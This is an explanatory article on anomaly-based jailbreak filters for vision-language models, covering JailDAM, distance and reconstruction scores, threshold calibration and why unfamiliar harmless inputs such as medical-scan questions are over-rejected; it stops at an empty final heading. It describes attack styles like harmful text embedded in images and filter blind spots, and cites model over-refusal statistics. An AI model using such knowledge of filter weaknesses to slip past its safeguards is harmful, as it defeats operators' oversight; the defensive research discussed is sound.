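# Why one-class anomaly detectors reject unfamiliar harmless inputs, and what contrastive detectors change

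## What does an anomaly-based safety filter do, and how are its errors counted?

An anomaly-based safety filter checks each input to an AI model against a set of harmless examples and rejects inputs that differ too much from them. Developers use such filters mainly against jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. The method comes from computer security, where researchers have looked for unusual behaviour to detect intruders since the late 1980s. They have known for almost as long that the method rejects unusual but harmless inputs along with attacks. One proposed remedy is the contrastive detector, which learns from both malicious and harmless examples and compares each input with both groups.

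### From request to verdict

Suppose a user uploads a chest scan and asks a chatbot whether it shows fluid around the lungs. The chatbot runs on a vision-language model, a language model that accepts images as well as text. Before replying, the model converts the image and the question into a sequence of small units called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, and these lists are the model's hidden states. Any list of numbers that a model uses to encode an input is called a representation of that input.

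The filter needs one representation for the whole request. Hua, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, use the hidden state of the last token at a layer near the middle of the model. In LLaVA, one of the open models they used, this state is a list of 4,096 numbers. It draws on everything before the last token, and the model would begin its answer from that point. Their detectors did much worse when they averaged over all the tokens instead. Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *JailDAM*, encode the image and the text with CLIP, a separate model, instead of using hidden states, so their filter also works for commercial systems whose internals outsiders cannot read.

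Next, the filter reduces the representation to a single number, the anomaly score. JailDAM does this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The score is the reconstruction error, which is low for inputs like those in the training data. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) defines the task more generally as finding a score, computed from a single pass of the prompt through the model, that separates benign prompts from jailbreaks. The paper does not consider whether a given prompt would actually produce a harmful answer, so a jailbreak that the model would have refused still counts as malicious.

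Last, the filter compares the score with a threshold and rejects any input that scores above it. Hua and colleagues trained JailDAM's autoencoder on a general collection of image questions and then measured its error on several kinds of input. The mean error was 0.0990 for benign questions from the same collection, 0.1576 for attacks, and 0.1660 for benign questions about medical scans, which were absent from the training data. A threshold of 0.13, for example, would accept the typical familiar question and reject the typical attack. It would also reject the typical scan question, so the user with the chest scan would get no answer.

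All of this can happen before the model writes its first word. In Hua and colleagues' timings, the model needed 0.638 seconds to read a request, and their two detectors added 0.026 and 0.036 seconds, or about 5.5% at most. Other designs keep checking while the model writes. *TrajGuard* (2026), for example, measures how far the hidden states lie from a benign reference at each step of the answer. A flag also doesn't have to end in rejection. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a cascade in which a classifier that needs more computation examines only the content that an earlier check has flagged. In such a system, a false alarm about the chest scan uses some extra computation, but the user loses the answer only if the later check is also wrong.

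The model may also refuse the question itself. A refusal has different causes from a filter's rejection and needs different measurements. A rejection can be read off the filter's score, whereas identifying a refusal requires interpreting text. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) used a language model to label 7,376 completions as comply, refuse or ambiguous, and counted the share of benign prompts that were refused. In practice, rejections and refusals are easy to confuse. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested models as screeners of biological sequences and found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the benign sequences. The paper treats such a refusal as a policy response that correlates with hazard, which is weaker than a finding that the sequence is hazardous. The measured detection rate changed by an order of magnitude depending on whether refusals were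 counted as detections or left out.

Over-rejection occurs when the filter blocks benign inputs that the model might have answered well. Hua and colleagues sometimes call this "over-refusal", though they also use that word for a model's own excessive caution.

### Unusual and malicious are different properties

An anomaly-based safety filter checks whether an input is unusual, but its owner wants to know whether the input is malicious. Malice depends on the sender's intent and has no fixed relation to how common the input is. Both common and unusual inputs can be harmless or malicious.

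| | Benign | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar to the filter** | A question about a photograph of a kitchen. The filter passes it, correctly. | A harmful request in the words of an ordinary one. The filter is likely to pass it, wrongly. |
| **Unfamiliar to the filter** | The question about the chest scan. The filter rejects it, wrongly. | A picture with a harmful instruction drawn into it as text. The filter rejects it, correctly. |

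The top right cell is the hardest to picture, but Hua and colleagues give a good example in a pair of questions about the shopping site Shopee. One user asks how to "snipe the best deals" there and the other asks how to "snipe someone". The questions share nearly all their words, so a filter that measured only surface resemblance would have little basis for telling them apart.

Security researchers met the same problem in computer networks. Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper, which founded the field, proposed that "security violations could be detected from abnormal patterns of system usage." In *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, Gates and Taylor (2006) distinguish several claims that later work had conflated. One is that attacks are anomalous. The converse, that anomalous activity is malicious, does not follow, yet an administrator who treats every anomaly as a probable attack relies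 on it. Another claim, that attacks are rare, is about frequency, and a frequent event can still depart from the expected pattern. Gates and Taylor also point out that malice depends on local rules. A military site may forbid file sharing between users' machines, while a university regards it as normal. The traffic could be identical in both places, so measuring it alone would not settle whether it was malicious. Their paper critiques other people's studies and contains no new experiment, but the mean errors for the medical scans show that anomalous inputs to a language-model filter can be harmless too.

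### Why builders choose anomaly detection anyway

An anomaly-based filter is attractive because it can be built without a collection of attacks. Nian and colleagues argue that any collection of unsafe inputs is incomplete because attack strategies keep changing. They add that practitioners often have no comprehensive jailbreak dataset and work from written policies about what counts as harmful. Benign examples are much easier to get. The filter in *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) models normal prompts using about 1,200 benign examples.

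This reasoning has a precedent in intrusion detection. Systems that match known attack signatures are precise on those attacks but fail entirely on new variants, while anomaly systems can catch previously unseen attacks but raise more false alarms (*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, 2026). Hua and colleagues argue that jailbreak filters that learn from attacks similarly tend to overfit to known patterns.

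Anomaly scoring is also faster than some rival methods, which alter the input in several ways and run the model on every version to see whether the answers diverge. An anomaly score needs only one encoding of the input and a little arithmetic.

Filters described as "trained without attacks" often still use some knowledge of harm. JailDAM compares each input with a list of unsafe concepts that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote from content policies. One version of the filter in *Hiding in Plain Text* uses harmful prompts to choose which layer to read. Neither filter uses attacks to fit its model of normal inputs.

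### Counting the errors

Suppose a filter's developers test it on 1,000 malicious and 1,000 benign inputs, then use it on a million inputs, of which one in a thousand is an attack. The counts below are hypothetical, and the filter has the same error rates in both settings.

| Setting | Inputs | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test | Malicious | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Balanced test | Benign | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
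| In use | Malicious | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| In use | Benign | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

The true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of malicious inputs that the filter flags: 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that it flags, which is 1% in both settings. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are malicious. It is 950 out of 960, or 99%, in the balanced test, but 950 out of 10,940, or about 9%, in use. Precision falls because the same filter receives far more benign inputs in use, and flagging 1% of them produces 9,990 false positives.

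The same result follows from Bayes' rule in its odds form, which *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) sets out for surveillance systems:

odds that a flagged input is malicious = (TPR / FPR) × odds before the flag

Here TPR / FPR is 95, so a flag multiplies the odds that an input is malicious by 95. The odds beforehand were 1 to 999, so they become 95 to 999, or roughly 1 to 10.5, which is again a probability of about 9%. A flagged input is therefore still probably harmless, even though the flag is strong evidence of malice.

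In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) concluded from this kind of calculation that the false alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector. Beznosov's course slides, *Intrusion Detection* (2012), reproduce the worked example from the later journal version, in which a system logs a million records a day and 20 of them belong to intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. The FPR also limits the invented filter. Raising its TPR from 95% to 100% would increase its precision in use from 8.7% to 9.1%, while halving its FPR would increase it to 16%.

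Published results have often fallen short of such demands. Gates and Taylor cite an intrusion detector with a 99.9% detection rate and a 14% false alarm rate, and complain that it was unclear whether the percentages referred to packets or to whole sessions.

How much low precision matters depends on what happens after a request is flagged. Precision matters most if a person reviews the flags or the operator suspends accounts because of them. If the filter simply blocks the request, the harm to ordinary users is the 9,990 blocked requests, and that number would hardly change if attacks were ten times rarer. The rate of one attack per thousand is only an assumption. Hua and colleagues note that benign requests dominate real traffic, but their benchmark contains equal numbers of attacks and benign requests.

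Precision depends on the proportions of benign and malicious inputs, so it should be compared across test sets with care. When Hua and colleagues added medical scan questions and plain text instructions to JailDAM's test, its precision fell from 94.9% to 56.9%. Adding any benign inputs would have caused part of that fall, even if the FPR had stayed the same. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on these proportions. It is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious input scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value of 1 means that every malicious input scores higher than every benign one.

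If three attacks score 0.12, 0.16 and 0.20, and three benign inputs score 0.08, 0.10 and 0.17 (the chest scan), the attack scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs of one attack and one benign input, so the AUROC is 0.78. Without the scan, it would be 1. JailDAM's AUROC fell from 0.913 to 0.706 when the unfamiliar benign data was added, so the deterioration did not come merely from a larger number of harmless inputs.

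AUROC has a limitation too, since it doesn't measure performance at any particular threshold. Hua and colleagues suggest that operators set the threshold so that the FPR stays below 1%, and they take AUROC values close to 0.99 as a sign that the filter would still catch most attacks. That is plausible but not guaranteed, because a small group of harmless but very strange inputs is enough to prevent it. If 1.4% of benign inputs score above every attack and the rest score below every attack, the AUROC is 0.986, but a threshold that flags only 1% of benign inputs catches no attacks.

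The FPR can also be low when a filter rejects much of such a group, because it is an average over whatever benign inputs the testers chose. For example, if questions about medical scans make up 2% of benign traffic, a filter that rejects half of them and no other benign inputs has an FPR of exactly 1%, even though a radiologist would find it useless. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that researchers should analyse false positives as closely as true positives.

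## How does a one-class detector decide that an input is an attack?

A one-class detector is an anomaly-based filter that developers fit only to benign examples. They choose how to describe those examples, and the detector scores each new input by how far it departs from that description. It classifies the input as an attack if the score is above a threshold, which developers set so that few benign inputs exceed it.

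Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, give the definition behind these methods. Suppose normal inputs follow a probability distribution with density p⁺(x), which is high where inputs are common and low where they are rare. The anomalies are the inputs in the low-density region:

anomalies = { x : p⁺(x) ≤ τ }

The cut-off τ is small enough that normal inputs seldom fall below it. The definition works only if most normal inputs occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs, which Ruff and colleagues call the concentration assumption. Anomalies can lie anywhere else.

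An input can have low density for several reasons. Ruff and colleagues use the example of a detector fitted to cats. A dog has low density because it isn't a cat, a LaPerm because it is a rare breed of cat, and a new breed because it did not exist when the data were collected. Essentially the same methods detect all three, but a jailbreak filter should catch only attacks, which correspond to the dog, and let through harmless inputs that are rare or new.

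Nobody knows p⁺ for the requests people send to a chatbot, so each score below is a substitute that developers can compute from a finite set of benign examples.

### The main scores

The Mahalanobis distance treats the benign data as a single cloud. It measures how far an input lies from the centre, relative to how widely the cloud spreads in that direction:

D(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

Here z is the input's representation and μ is the mean of the benign representations. Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the representation varies and how the numbers vary together. Suppose a representation has two numbers, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both an ordinary distance of 1.41 from the centre. Their Mahalanobis distances are 1.03 and 4.47. The second is larger because benign inputs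 rarely have one number high and the other low.

Σ is hard to estimate. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million distinct variances and covariances, and Hua and colleagues fitted one such detector to just 414 benign examples. The ordinary estimate of Σ then has no inverse, because 414 points can vary in at most 413 directions, so they regularised the estimate. One standard way is to mix in a multiple of the identity matrix, which gives every direction at least some spread.

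Nearest-neighbour scores avoid the covariance matrix altogether. The detector stores the benign representations, scaled to length 1, and measures the distance from a new input to the k-th closest of them:

r(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

A large distance means few benign examples lie nearby. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (Diers and Pigorsch, 2022) describes this distance as an indirect estimate of local density. Developers usually set k above 1 so that one stray example in the benign data cannot make an input look normal. Hua and colleagues used k = 3 for their benign-only detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) points out that the method assumes nothing about the shape of the benign data, and that modern search software finds approximate neighbours among billions of images in milliseconds.

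These two scores can disagree. If the benign data form tight clusters around −3 and 3 on a line, with a mean of 0, a new input at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, the lowest possible score. But its nearest-neighbour distance is about 3, far larger than the distances within either cluster. So whether an input counts as anomalous depends partly on how the developers chose to describe the benign data.

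An autoencoder's reconstruction error is a third kind of score. If D(x) is the network's reconstruction of x, the error is

e(x) = ‖x − D(x)‖²

Compression leaves the network too little room to copy every detail, so it has to rely on regularities in the training data. An input without those regularities usually comes out distorted. In the simplest case, a network with no nonlinear steps learns a flat surface through the benign data, and the score is the squared distance from that surface. An input on the surface therefore scores zero, even if it is far from every benign example. Nonlinear networks learn curved surfaces, but they too can reconstruct some unfamiliar inputs well.

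Other methods draw a boundary around the benign data. Support vector data description (SVDD) looks for a small sphere that contains most of the examples, after a mapping φ has transformed them. It chooses the centre c and radius R that minimise

R² + (1 / νn) Σᵢ max(0, ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² − R²)

The first term favours a small sphere, and the second adds a penalty for each of the n training examples that falls outside it. The parameter ν, between 0 and 1, limits the share of training examples left outside. The score for a new input x is ‖φ(x) − c‖² − R², which is positive if φ(x) is outside the sphere. The one-class support vector machine instead fits a flat boundary that separates most of the mapped data from the origin by the widest possible margin. With some common mappings, including that of the Gaussian kernel, the two methods give the same boundary.

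Deep SVDD replaces the fixed mapping with a neural network and trains it to place benign examples close to a centre. An input's score is its squared distance from that centre. A network that maps every input to the centre would have no training error but would detect nothing, so developers fix the centre before training and restrict the form of the network to prevent this.

The isolation forest uses neither distances nor a boundary. Each tree in the forest picks one of the numbers in the representation at random, splits the data at a random value, and repeats this until every point is alone. As Diers and Pigorsch explain, a point that needs few splits is more of an outlier. The standard score is

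s(x) = 2^(−h(x) / c(n))

where h(x) is the average number of splits needed to isolate x, and c(n) is the number expected for a typical point among n. For trees grown on 256 points, c is about 10.2. A point that takes four splits on average scores 0.76, while one that takes ten scores about 0.51. Computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the dataset. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, apply this kind of detector to the way a prompt's nearest benign neighbours change from layer to layer.

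### What the threshold guarantees

None of these scores has a natural cut-off, so developers usually set one using the scores of benign data. For example, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) computes the distance from each of the n reference examples to its k-th nearest neighbour, sorts the distances in ascending order, and uses the one at position n(1 − α) as the threshold. With 1,000 examples and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 950th smallest distance, and 50 reference examples lie above it.

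It is safer to calibrate on examples that played no part in fitting the detector. An autoencoder tends to reconstruct its own training examples better than fresh ones, so a threshold based on their errors would be too low and the FPR would be higher than intended. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, therefore split the benign data in two. One part trains the score, and the other supplies n calibration scores. For a new input x, they compute a p-value, written here for scores that rise with anomaly:

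p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s(x)) / (n + 1)

The filter rejects x if p(x) is at most α. With 99 calibration inputs and α = 0.05, it rejects x if at most four calibration scores are at least as high as x's, so that x ranks among the top five of the 100 scores. If x comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, it is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so the chance of rejection is 5%. This result doesn't depend on the type of score or the shape of the data.

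The number of benign calibration inputs, n, limits how low the FPR can be set, because p(x) can never be smaller than 1 / (n + 1). The intrusion detector in Beznosov's example needed an FPR of about 1 in 100,000. To guarantee that rate with this rule, its developers would need at least 99,999 benign calibration inputs, because with fewer the rule would reject nothing.

The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets that the developers might have drawn. Bates and colleagues stress that an "unlucky" set can leave a developer with a higher rate. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, set the thresholds for several detectors at a 5% FPR using 200 benign prompts. With that sample size, the true rate for new prompts from the same source would usually be between 2.5% and 8%. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter calibration that keeps the rate below the chosen level with a preset probability,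 such as 95%, but it tends to catch fewer outliers.

Even the stricter version doesn't guarantee how many attacks the filter catches. A filter that gave every input a random score would meet the 5% guarantee but catch only 5% of attacks. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) stresses that the choice of score determines how well the method flags outliers.

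For an ordinary user, the most important condition is that the new input comes from the same source as the calibration data. In *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026), the hypothesis being tested is that the test input follows the same distribution as the calibration data. A small p-value is evidence against that hypothesis, not against the hypothesis that the input is harmless. If developers calibrate a filter on questions about everyday photographs, they can promise that it will reject about 5% of further questions of that kind. That guarantee doesn't cover questions about chest scans, so the filter could reject anywhere from 0 to 100% of them.

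### How JailDAM turns harmful concepts into a benign-only score

JailDAM, the autoencoder filter from Nian and colleagues, follows the same procedure but adds an unusual representation. The developers give GPT-4o a category of harm, such as privacy violations, and ask for short phrases, or concepts, associated with it. These include "Data breaches" and "Phishing attempts", but also harmless phrases such as "Personal data". The list for hate speech includes "Social media posts" and "Online forums". The developers used 40 concepts for each category. CLIP converts the concepts into representations, which together form the memory bank.

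When a request arrives, CLIP encodes its text and its image separately. JailDAM then compares each encoding with the bank:

Z = softmax( E(S) · Pᵀ / √d )

E(S) is the encoding of the text or image, P contains the encoded concepts, and d scales the result. The softmax turns the similarities into attention scores, which are positive numbers that sum to 1. These measure how similar the input is to each concept relative to the others, so an input equally unlike every concept would get the same scores as one equally like every concept. A holiday photograph therefore gets attention scores that sum to 1 even if it has nothing to do with any of the harms.

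JailDAM joins the text and image scores into one list and passes it to an autoencoder, which Nian and colleagues trained to reconstruct such lists for safe inputs. If the reconstruction error exceeds a preset threshold, JailDAM flags the request. Strong resemblance to a harmful concept isn't enough by itself to get a request flagged. For example, if the safe training data contained many questions about money laundering, the autoencoder could learn that high attention to that concept is normal.

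JailDAM can use harmful concepts and still count as a method with no harmful training data because the concepts determine what the filter measures about an input, while the safe examples determine which measurements are normal. However, Nian and colleagues compared eight bank sizes on the jailbreak detection task and found the best results at roughly 20 to 40 concepts per category. If that comparison guided their choice of 40, they used attacks to tune the filter.

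### Can a harmless input change the memory bank?

JailDAM also updates the bank while in use, to adapt to new attacks without further training. For a selected input, it finds the most similar concepts and subtracts their weighted average from the input's encoding. The remainder represents what the existing concepts don't cover, and JailDAM replaces its least-used concept with it.

The paper gives two conflicting conditions for selecting an input. In the method section and its equation, the update happens when the highest attention score exceeds a threshold, which Nian and colleagues take to mean that the input is probably harmful. In the overview diagram's caption, it happens when similarity to the bank is low.

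A harmless input can trigger the update under either condition, because neither checks for harm. If high attention is the trigger, a question about how to report a stolen car could set off the update, since "Stolen vehicles" is one of the concepts. Under the caption's rule, harmless inputs unlike anything in the bank, such as the question about the chest scan, are likely to trigger it.

The scan's remainder would then be stored in a bank of supposedly unsafe concepts, but the autoencoder would not be retrained. The replaced concept probably mattered little in the attention scores used to train it. A second chest scan would probably resemble the new entry and produce an attention pattern that the autoencoder was not trained to reconstruct. The reconstruction error would then rise, so one harmless scan could make the filter more likely to reject a later user's scan. This is an inference from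 the design, not an experimental result.

In Nian and colleagues' experiments, updating raised AUROC from 0.904 to 0.947 on MM-SafetyBench, a collection of harmful requests paired with relevant images. It also raised AUROC from 0.838 to 0.945 on FigStep, which puts harmful instructions inside images, and from 0.853 to 0.873 on JailBreakV-28K, which includes many attacks first developed for text-only models. But attacks made up 528 of the 746 test samples, so an update was much more likely to store something harmful than it would be in ordinary traffic.

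### What JailDAM's own evaluation measured

Nian and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.955 for JailDAM on the three attack collections combined, compared with 0.851 for the best competing detector, GradSafe, which examines a model's gradients. JailDAM's scores on the individual collections were 0.947 for MM-SafetyBench, 0.961 for FigStep and 0.947 for JailBreakV-28K. The last two are higher than the scores in the test of updating, so the two sets presumably come from different runs or settings. JailDAM took 15 minutes to train, and its detection was about 60 times faster than the next fastest method's.

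Nian and colleagues also built a complete defence, JailDAM-D, which adds an instruction to refuse whenever the filter flags a request. On two versions of LLaVA and on GPT-4o mini, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.975 and 0.995. It did less well with CogVLM, another vision-language model, where it stopped 75% of the JailBreakV-28K attacks. Precision averaged 0.98, which they take as a sign that the defence rarely blocks harmless requests.

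All 218 benign test samples behind these results came from one collection, MM-Vet, which tests general skills in answering questions about images. According to Hua and colleagues, JailDAM was trained on 414 questions, or 80% of a later version called MM-Vet-v2, and tested on the remaining 20%. If so, the benign test questions come from the same source as the training data. A one-class detector should perform best under these conditions, and JailDAM did much worse when Hua and colleagues added benign questions from other sources.

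Hua and colleagues also ran simpler one-class detectors under this protocol, fitting them to the same 414 benign questions. With hidden states from LLaVA, the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.994 and the nearest-neighbour distance 0.964. With representations from FLAVA, a separate model for images and text, they reached 0.977 and 0.887. Three of these four detectors scored higher than JailDAM's 0.955 without a list of harmful concepts or any updating.

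Such high scores may mean that the representations contain a lot of information about harm, or that the test is easy. All the benign questions came from MM-Vet and none of the attacks did, so a detector could achieve a perfect AUROC by recognising MM-Vet questions, without detecting harm.

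## Why does an unfamiliar harmless input look like an attack?

A one-class detector measures how far an input lies from the benign training data, and an input can lie far away for reasons unrelated to harm.

Suppose the representation of a request contains only two numbers. One measures intent: it is close to 0 for ordinary requests and rises with signs of a harmful aim. The other measures topic: it is close to 0 for everyday photographs and rises as the subject moves away from them. A developer fits the detector to benign questions about everyday photographs. Across these questions each number has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the two vary independently. The Mahalanobis distance is then the ordinary distance from the point (0, 0):

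D = √(intent² + topic²)

The filter rejects any input with a distance above 3. If both numbers follow a normal distribution, it rejects about 1.1% (e^(−9/2)) of familiar benign questions.

Two new requests arrive, an attack on a familiar topic at (4, 0) and the harmless question about the chest scan at (0, 5). The attack scores 4 and the scan question scores 5, so the filter rejects both. It also ranks the scan question as worse, so an operator who reviewed the highest scores first would read it before the attack.

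The same thing happens to whole groups of requests. Each group in the table below has the same spread as the training data but a different centre.

| Group | Centre (intent, topic) | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar benign questions | (0, 0) | 1.1% |
| Attacks on familiar topics | (4, 0) | 87% |
| Harmless scan questions | (0, 5) | 98% |

The filter rejects a larger share of the harmless scan questions than of the attacks. Moving the threshold doesn't help. To let through 95% of the scan questions, the developer would have to raise it to about 6.7, and the filter would then catch fewer than 1% of the attacks.

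The distance of 5 is an assumption, and the rejection rate depends on it. If the harmless group were centred at (0, 2), the detector would reject about 21% of its requests. That is far less than 98% but still about 19 times the rate for familiar questions.

In this example, distance carries no information about intent, the threshold's guarantee doesn't cover a new kind of input, and differences unrelated to harm add to the score. These problems need separate treatment because fixing one may not fix the others.

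### Distance has no sign for intent

The formula squares the two numbers, adds them and takes the square root. Inputs at (5, 0), (3, 4) and (0, 5) therefore all score 5, regardless of which number is large. Squaring also removes the sign, so a request at (−4, 0), which carries unusually strong signs of a harmless purpose, scores 4, the same as the attack.

Treating all directions alike is a reasonable default for a developer who knows nothing about attacks, but it makes detection measurably worse. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution centred at 0, and the inputs to be detected follow one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC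 of about 0.86. Ranking them by the number itself gives 0.92, because familiar inputs far below 0 no longer look suspicious.

A model that wrongly placed the familiar data far to the left would also produce that better ranking. It would detect the other data better than the correct model does, even though it would describe the familiar data very badly. Describing benign inputs more accurately therefore does not guarantee better detection.

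Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real images. They used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and fitted a separate normal distribution to each category's representations. They then gradually replaced the estimated covariance matrices with the identity matrix, which ignores how the representations vary. With each step, the model fitted the familiar photographs less well but detected unfamiliar ones better.

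A one-class detector has only an input's probability among familiar inputs. It lacks the input's probability among the things it is supposed to catch. Dividing this second probability by the first gives the likelihood ratio, which contrastive detectors try to approximate. In the two-axis example, the scan question is improbable among familiar benign questions, but it would also be improbable among attacks on familiar topics.

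### The threshold's guarantee lapses on new kinds of input

A false positive rate calibrated on benign data holds only for inputs from the same source. The threshold that gives 1.1% on that source gives 98% on scan questions. The overall false positive rate can make this easy to miss. If scan questions make up 5% of benign requests, the overall rate is only about 6%, but more than four fifths of the false positives are scan questions.

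Researchers distinguish between semantic shift, where inputs belong to a new class, and covariate shift, where inputs look different but their correct labels stay the same. An aeroplane is a semantic shift for a classifier that has learned only cats and dogs. A jailbreak filter's labels are benign and malicious, so an unfamiliar but harmless scan question is a covariate shift, because "benign" is still the right label. Li and colleagues argue that for mild covariate shifts, such as images from different hospitals, users often want a model that handles the new inputs instead of merely flagging them. A jailbreak filter also needs to handle such inputs, and scoring them by their distance from the training data makes that harder.

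The argument predates language models. Suppose a company fits an anomaly detector to a month of office network traffic, then moves its backups to a new service. Every night, the company now sends large transfers to an outside address that isn't in the training data. This traffic is anomalous but harmless, as in Gates and Taylor's objection. Recalibrating the detector once wouldn't solve the problem for long, because the company will keep adopting new software.

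A chatbot's operator has a harder job than the company's administrator. The company can list its own software and tell the detector's developers about changes in advance, but nobody can list the topics the public will bring to a chatbot next year. Hua and colleagues argue that treating high reconstruction error as a sign of attack is sound only in a closed world, where the detector receives no benign inputs from new domains. A general-purpose chatbot normally receives such inputs.

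### Directions unrelated to harm still add distance

Describing each request with two numbers is a generous simplification. LLaVA's hidden states have 4,096. Suppose only one of these measures intent, while the others record things like topic, language, length and image quality. If all 4,096 vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance of a familiar benign input from the mean averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91.

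An attack 4 units along the intent direction adds 16 to the sum of squared deviations, less than a fifth of that sum's standard deviation. A random attack would therefore outscore a random benign input only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A harmless input whose expected value is shifted by a tenth of a standard deviation in each of the 4,096 directions adds 4,096 × 0.1², or about 41. It scores higher than the attack on average because many small differences unrelated to harm add up to more than one large difference in intent.

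This calculation exaggerates the problem for real hidden states. The Mahalanobis detector that Hua and colleagues fitted to the same 4,096 numbers achieved an AUROC of 0.994 on JailDAM's test. Harm may affect many directions in LLaVA's hidden states, or the attacks may have differed from the benign questions in ways unrelated to harm. Such a difference raises the score of any input that has it, so a detector can do well on a test where only the attacks are unfamiliar and still reject unfamiliar harmless requests.

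Li and colleagues measured how much irrelevant directions impair the detection of unfamiliar images. They took representations from four image classifiers trained on ImageNet and used the Mahalanobis distance to separate ImageNet photographs from three unfamiliar collections, ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist. They then repeated the test with most of the directions removed. To choose which to keep, they applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the familiar and unfamiliar images together. They tried keeping 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions and reported the number that gave the highest AUROC.

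Keeping only these directions and discarding the rest raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images to estimate the best result any method could get from the same representations. For the two transformer classifiers, removing the irrelevant directions closed nearly the whole gap between the Mahalanobis distance's performance and that estimate.

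Developers couldn't get this gain in practice, because it depended on having the unfamiliar images in advance. They also couldn't choose the directions once and reuse them. With one of the transformers, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that collection but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist significantly worse. Larger models reduced the problem, but even with a very large model pre-trained on internet-scale data, selecting the right directions recovered much of the remaining gap.

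### What carries over from images to safety filters

In Li and colleagues' tests, the unfamiliar images were the targets, so the detector was right to flag them. A safety filter should let unfamiliar harmless inputs through. The experiments therefore don't directly measure how many harmless requests a jailbreak filter would avoid blocking if it ignored irrelevant directions, and the 10-point figure can't be used as an estimate.

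The underlying difficulty does carry over, because it comes from the geometry and not from the images. In the two-axis example, ignoring topic would give the scan question a score of 0 and leave the attack at 4. But the benign data give the developer no reason to ignore topic instead of intent. Both axes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in those data, so a detector fitted to them treats the two axes the same way. Choosing between them requires some knowledge of what attacks look like.

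Safety training is one reason to expect language models to do better than the image classifiers. Training does little to make a classifier learn features that its categories don't require. When Li and colleagues trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, the Mahalanobis distance barely separated dogs from the familiar images (AUROC 0.537). A chatbot with safety training has to distinguish harmful from harmless requests to refuse the right ones, so its hidden states are more likely to contain a usable signal of intent.

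*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a signal separating safe from unsafe inputs exists, and that a distance based only on safe examples recovers just part of it. The paper compares one such distance, the Mahalanobis distance, with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled safe and unsafe examples which numbers to weight. Across six language models, AUROC ranged from 0.972 to 0.993 for the probe and from 0.756 to 0.914 for the Mahalanobis distance. Irrelevant directions may not explain the whole gap, because estimating a large covariance matrix also introduces errors.

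Chen and colleagues also tried discarding most of the representation without using unsafe examples. They converted each hidden state into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input, then scored inputs on the features most often active in safe data. Compared with the Mahalanobis distance, this raised AUROC from 0.843 to 0.900 on GPT-oss 20B but lowered it from 0.901 to 0.856 on Gemma 4 26B. How often a feature is active in safe text apparently doesn't reliably indicate whether it matters for harm.

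Hua and colleagues tested the effect of the number of directions separately from the effect of which directions are chosen. They ran a Mahalanobis-distance detector on three versions of the hidden states: the full vectors, 256 PCA directions, and 256 numbers from a projection trained on labelled benign and malicious examples.

| Model | All numbers | PCA, 256 directions | Trained projection, 256 numbers |
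|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.950 | 0.962 | 0.986 |
| InternVL | 0.810 | 0.832 | 0.950 |

The values are AUROCs. PCA and the trained projection reduce the representation to the same number of dimensions, but the trained projection helped far more, especially on InternVL, another vision-language model. PCA keeps the directions in which inputs vary most, and these may reflect subject or format more than harm. The comparison shows that irrelevant directions worsen distance scores on the kind of representation that jailbreak filters use, but it doesn't test one-class detection, because this detector measures distance to both benign and malicious examples.

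### JailDAM and the medical scans

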